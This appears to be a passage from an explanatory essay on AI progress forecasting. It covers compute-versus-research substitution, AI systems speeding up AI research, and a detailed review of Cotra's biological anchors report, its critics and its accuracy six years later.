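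The data are too weak to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch's estimate for the same company and year implies about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs. A constant error in this ratio would not affect $\sigma$, but a change in the ratio over time would. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be "badly wrong", because their assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

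Much of the interest in $\sigma$ comes from the idea of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. These systems could do a huge amount of thinking, but the laboratory would still have the same number of processors for experiments. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosion is plausible if $\sigma$ is above 1 and implausible if it is below. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves this possibility out of its model.

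### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do part of the thinking in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues collected figures that companies have published about their own work. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company reported that each of its engineers was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an April test of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

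All these figures are self-reported, and none measures how much faster AI research is going. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and people tend to misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Company tests suggest that AI systems are better at some parts of research than others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, where a program can measure every attempt, but the models did badly at complex debugging. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, draws on four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in choosing ideas and in carrying them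 out.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's help with AI research is already enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute. They measured AI capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index. From past trends, they estimated that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which raises the index by about one point. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

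Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9%. The index for Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain in productivity spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a one-point improvement in AI leads to only about 0.6 of a further point, so each successive gain is smaller than the last. The true value is probably lower, since the calculation uses the fourfold figure. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", but think they are getting stronger and could cross the threshold in the near future.

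The threshold is uncertain because its calculation treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, which the evidence on transformers and LSTMs contradicts. The calculation also relies on estimates of how quickly research effort grew before laboratories began using so much compute to run AI coding tools.

AI may also help most where tests need little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains from making existing models run efficiently than from designing new architectures, because a computer can time a program in seconds, while testing a new architecture may need a large training run. Efficiency gains can run out. A program that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If two steps each account for half the cost of a training run and AI cuts the cost of one by 99%, the whole run still costs just over half as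 much as before.

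## The biological anchors forecast: pricing missing knowledge in compute

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) if researchers had only the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and a few years to work with them. Her report defines TAI as a system that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at around 30% a year. In terms of the trade-off curve, she fixed insight at its 2020 level and estimated how much compute would make up for the missing knowledge.

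Earlier forecasters had compared the speed of computers with that of a working brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) names Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg as the pioneers of this method, and notes that in 1999 Moravec moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040. Cotra estimated the cost of training as well as the speed of the finished system. She then projected hardware prices, spending and better algorithms to find when somebody could afford the training. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten.

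### Six estimates of the bill

Nobody knew the compute requirement, so Cotra started from quantities in biology and adjusted them. She gave each of these anchors a range of values and a probability of being roughly right:

| Anchor | Median training compute in FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
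| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor assumes a machine can learn about as efficiently as a child. Cotra assumed the brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP a second. Growing up takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, which gives $10^{24}$ FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She also thought a company would already have built the system if it were this affordable, so she raised the median to $10^{28}$.

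The three neural network anchors assume a network like those of 2020, but much bigger. It performs $10^{16}$ FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her figure for the brain, and has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, or 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Its training takes

$$F \times H \times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is the FLOP per second of experience, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples a network of that size needs. $H$ is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed for one useful example. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. A model that must learn how to pick up a new profession might have to work for months before anyone could tell whether it was learning well.

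Cotra estimated the compute needed for a smaller problem, training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed a model with 3 billion parameters that runs at $10^{11}$ FLOP per second, and one hour of play per training example. With her values of $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the model needs about 65 billion examples and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. She suggested that no such model existed because nobody had paid to train one. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few actions as people need. This fits her view that existing kinds of network could learn this way, but it doesn't test her compute estimate, because Astra also benefited from six years of better methods.

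The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. Its median is 32 seconds in the short version, nine hours in the medium version and one year in the long version. In favor of long horizons, she argues that evolution selected animals for learning quickly, with feedback only once a generation. In favor of shorter ones, she argues that developers can have models imitate people, reward steps that people judge promising, or train a model on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over to long ones.

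The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon, but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution selected among compact genomes that describe brains, rather than setting each connection in a brain separately. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a network like this, because each parameter would have to control millions of operations. She found the anchor more useful as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training would need long horizons.

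### Enlargement, search and a learner already in hand

The neural network anchors estimate the compute needed to enlarge a known design. The evolution anchor estimates the compute needed to find a design by nearly blind search, starting from something like a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. The genome anchor falls between them because it assumes that people have found a compact way to describe a brain but still have to search for the right description.

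The lifetime anchor assumes that somebody already has a learning method as good as a child's. It counts only the compute for using that method once, without any enlargement or search for a design. Before Cotra's adjustments, a lifetime takes $10^{24}$ FLOP and evolution takes $10^{41}$. The ratio, $10^{17}$, is a rough measure of how much more compute is needed when nobody knows how to build a good learner.

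Enlargement and search are harder to separate at the long horizon, because gradient descent would be searching for a network that has its own efficient way of learning, much as evolution did. The compute required is also relatively close to evolution's, at a thousandth of the amount.

Published accounts give different figures for evolution. Alexander's later review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts it at $10^{45}$ FLOP, but Cotra's own calculation gives $10^{41}$. She estimated that nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, with about $10^{21}$ alive at a time and each brain performing $10^4$ FLOP a second:

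$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41}.$$

Nematodes contribute significantly to the total. By her figures, they perform about $10^{25}$ FLOP a second, slightly more than the $7 \times 10^{24}$ performed by all living humans, and for most of history there were far fewer humans or none. Estimates of the nematode population range from $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$, so that number alone could move the answer tenfold in either direction.

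### Does evolution prove that search works?

Evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without any understanding of how intelligence works. If it did this with a finite amount of computation, researchers with the same amount should be able to do it too, however little they know. The evolution anchor would then be an upper limit on the compute needed to make up for missing knowledge.

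Researchers could probably search more efficiently than evolution did. Cotra points out that the size of animal populations depended on food and space, with no pressure to save computation, and that luck often decided which animals survived. Researchers could use smaller populations and tests less affected by luck. She gave about a 90% chance that $10^{41}$ FLOP or less would be enough. Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, defended this use of her report in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

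Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised a difficulty with such arguments in 2012. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however rare that is. Suppose evolution on a suitable planet takes $10^{41}$ FLOP and produces intelligence on one such planet in a million. Repeating it until it worked would then take about $10^{47}$ FLOP, but people on the planet where it worked would see only the $10^{41}$ FLOP of their own history.

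Shulman and Bostrom also described evidence that this selection effect distorts less. Octopuses and crows learn well, and their ancestors separated from ours long before intelligence evolved in any of these lineages. Our existence doesn't guarantee that octopuses and crows would become intelligent too, so evolution can probably reach their level without extraordinary luck. The evidence is much weaker for the remaining steps to human intelligence, which happened only once. How much the selection effect matters also depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence that observers are common, which is a disputed question in probability.

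Machine learning offers evidence that doesn't depend on how lucky Earth was. DeepMind used about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. By Cotra's figures, evolution used that much in less than a second. If researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. This is good evidence that researchers can be more efficient than blind search on some tasks. However, StarCraft gives a program a score and a fast simulator, which few jobs provide.

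Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, raised a separate objection that Cotra counted the computation done by animals' brains but left out their environment. Sempere argued that simulating the environment might take as much compute as the animals or more, since a simulation would have to calculate the weather, food and predators that nature provided.

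The compute needed to simulate the environment depends on the detail required. Giving the environment as much compute as the brains would only double the total. That would allow about $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP a second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, which is enough for detailed video-game physics, but only 10,000 FLOP a second for each nematode. If simulating each worm's surroundings took $10^{11}$ FLOP a second, the total would rise to about $10^{48}$ FLOP.

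Cotra expected environments to take much less compute than the models inside them. Text needs almost no simulation, and the rules of Go were enough for AlphaZero to become superhuman at the game. But nobody knows the simplest world in which general intelligence would evolve, so $10^{41}$ is a guess at the upper limit. That uncertainty hardly affects Cotra's median date, because she gave the evolution anchor only a 10% chance. It matters more to anyone who relies on evolution to argue that transformative AI must become affordable this century.

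### Brains and designers

Yudkowsky objected to Moravec's forecast on the grounds that the amount of computation biology uses is weak evidence of how much a designer needs. The same objection applies to all of Cotra's anchors. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he is confident that a skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain performs.

His main reason is that neurons are slow. Most fire far fewer than 200 times a second, so recognising something at a glance can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can simulate many slow ones by doing their jobs in turn. The reverse is not always possible, because some calculations need the result of one step before starting the next. Chips can also do exact arithmetic, which noisy neurons do badly. He adds that the brain uses about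 half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation.

These are good reasons to think that a brain uses more compute than the minimum. They don't show how much more, or how soon people will find ways to use less, and a brain that wastes energy doesn't necessarily waste operations. Cotra had considered how human technology compares with nature, and a brief investigation by Paul Christiano found that manufactured devices typically used 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts. Designers may do worse than biology for a long time, even if they can eventually beat it.

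Yudkowsky also doubted that algorithms improve along a smooth curve. He proposed a test, which Astral Codex Ten's earlier review recounts. If new ideas had only reduced the compute needed at the slow, steady rate that Cotra assumed, then researchers using old techniques and about 50 times more compute should match the deep learning of 2021. The Netflix Prize suggests that the methods of 2007 could not have done so, because they gained little from bigger networks.

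The same review's possible answer is that insight is a kind of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had included. A program could in principle play Go perfectly by searching every possible game, so any insight about Go only makes a possible calculation more efficient. This works as a definition but does not help the forecast, because an idea that replaces an impossible search can reduce the compute needed by a far larger factor than any steady yearly rate, and it can arrive in any year.

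### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, described what such an idea might do in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm and will eventually discover it. He said he did not fully believe these assumptions, and he offered no evidence for them.

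If they hold, Cotra's reasons for dismissing the lifetime anchor become much weaker. Existing networks need far more data than children do, but a brain-like algorithm should learn about as efficiently as a brain. Nobody knew how such an algorithm worked, which is why companies had not trained one for a few million dollars.

Byrnes also rejected the factor of 1,000 that Cotra added to a lifetime's compute. The estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP a second is already for a computer imitating a brain's neurons, so he thought that a further penalty for inefficient human design counted the same inefficiency twice. He expected the true factor to be well below 1. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a programmer who understands that a ring of 30 neurons serves to produce a repeating rhythm can instead write a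 single line of code that calculates a sine wave.

He concluded that training could plausibly cost less than $10 million, and that engineers might need less than ten years to get from understanding the algorithm to using it on an industrial scale. By "plausibly" he meant a chance of more than about 25%, given his assumptions.

This is close to McCarthy's view that computers were already fast enough and only the program was missing, and it is as hard to test because nobody has the algorithm. Byrnes estimated the compute needed to use the algorithm but not to find it. If neuroscientists work it out by studying brains, finding it may take little compute. If they can't, the search could take an unknown share of the $10^{17}$-fold gap in compute between a lifetime and evolution.

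### The forecast six years later

In a 2026 review, Alexander judges that Cotra's general approach was right but that her forecast date was about twenty years too late. He uses a 2025 assessment in which John Crox compared her numbers, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with data from Epoch AI. The crucial number is the growth in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

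On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200%, or threefold. Actual compute grew 3.6-fold a year by Epoch's data, compared with the 2.8-fold that her other figures imply.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, but assumed slower progress than they measured, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative system. Astral Codex Ten blames the choice of an easy target, since algorithms improve faster on harder tasks. That may be part of the explanation, but Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target and found nearly the same rate. Language models may simply have improved faster than image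 models.

A simplified version of the forecast shows the size of the error. The medium-horizon anchor is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute, which was about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 20 years, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 11, in 2031. Davidson's more detailed model gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch's numbers into it.

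The choice of anchor still matters, because the short and long anchors differ by a factor of ten million. That is about seven years of growth even at the faster rate, nearly as much as the nine years that correcting the growth rate takes off the forecast. Alexander, however, thinks the differences between horizons are small compared with the effect of algorithmic progress.

He also says the seconds-long horizon is ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the economy. This seems to confuse two measures. METR's time horizon is the length of task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's is the amount of experience behind each training example. She thought skills learned on short examples might carry over to long tasks, and models trained largely to predict the next token now do work that takes people hours.

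Alexander thinks there has been no paradigm shift so far of the kind Yudkowsky expected. He counts two sharp changes in the trends, the faster growth of training runs from around 2010 and the arrival of test-time compute in 2024, but thinks neither qualifies. What counts as a paradigm shift is a matter of judgement. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before Cotra's median date, either because deep learning worked sooner than she thought or because somebody found something better. Alexander credits him with being right for the first reason.

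### Were the ideas separate from the compute?

Cotra's figures imply that better algorithms would supply about 20% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, but by Epoch's figures they supplied 46%. Taken at face value, Epoch's figures mean that better algorithms contributed almost as much as hardware and spending combined, even in a period known for making models bigger.

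Multiplying the two growth rates treats them as independent, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes an apparent gain of 63% a year, twice the total rate Cotra assumed, to enlarging one fixed design. Some of Cotra's apparent error about algorithmic progress may therefore come from growing compute.

The review does not discuss this possibility. It makes little difference to a forecast in which compute keeps growing, because the product of the two rates is the same however the gains are divided between them. But if spending on compute slowed, much of the threefold gain might disappear, which would change the forecast a great deal.

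Alexander also leaves open whether averaging such different anchors was a sound method or a lucky one. He notes that the medium-horizon anchor is near the middle of the range, so using it alone would have given almost the same date. Nobody can check the anchors until somebody builds a transformative system. Even then, its training compute would only set an upper limit on what the task required, because a method needing far less might still be undiscovered.
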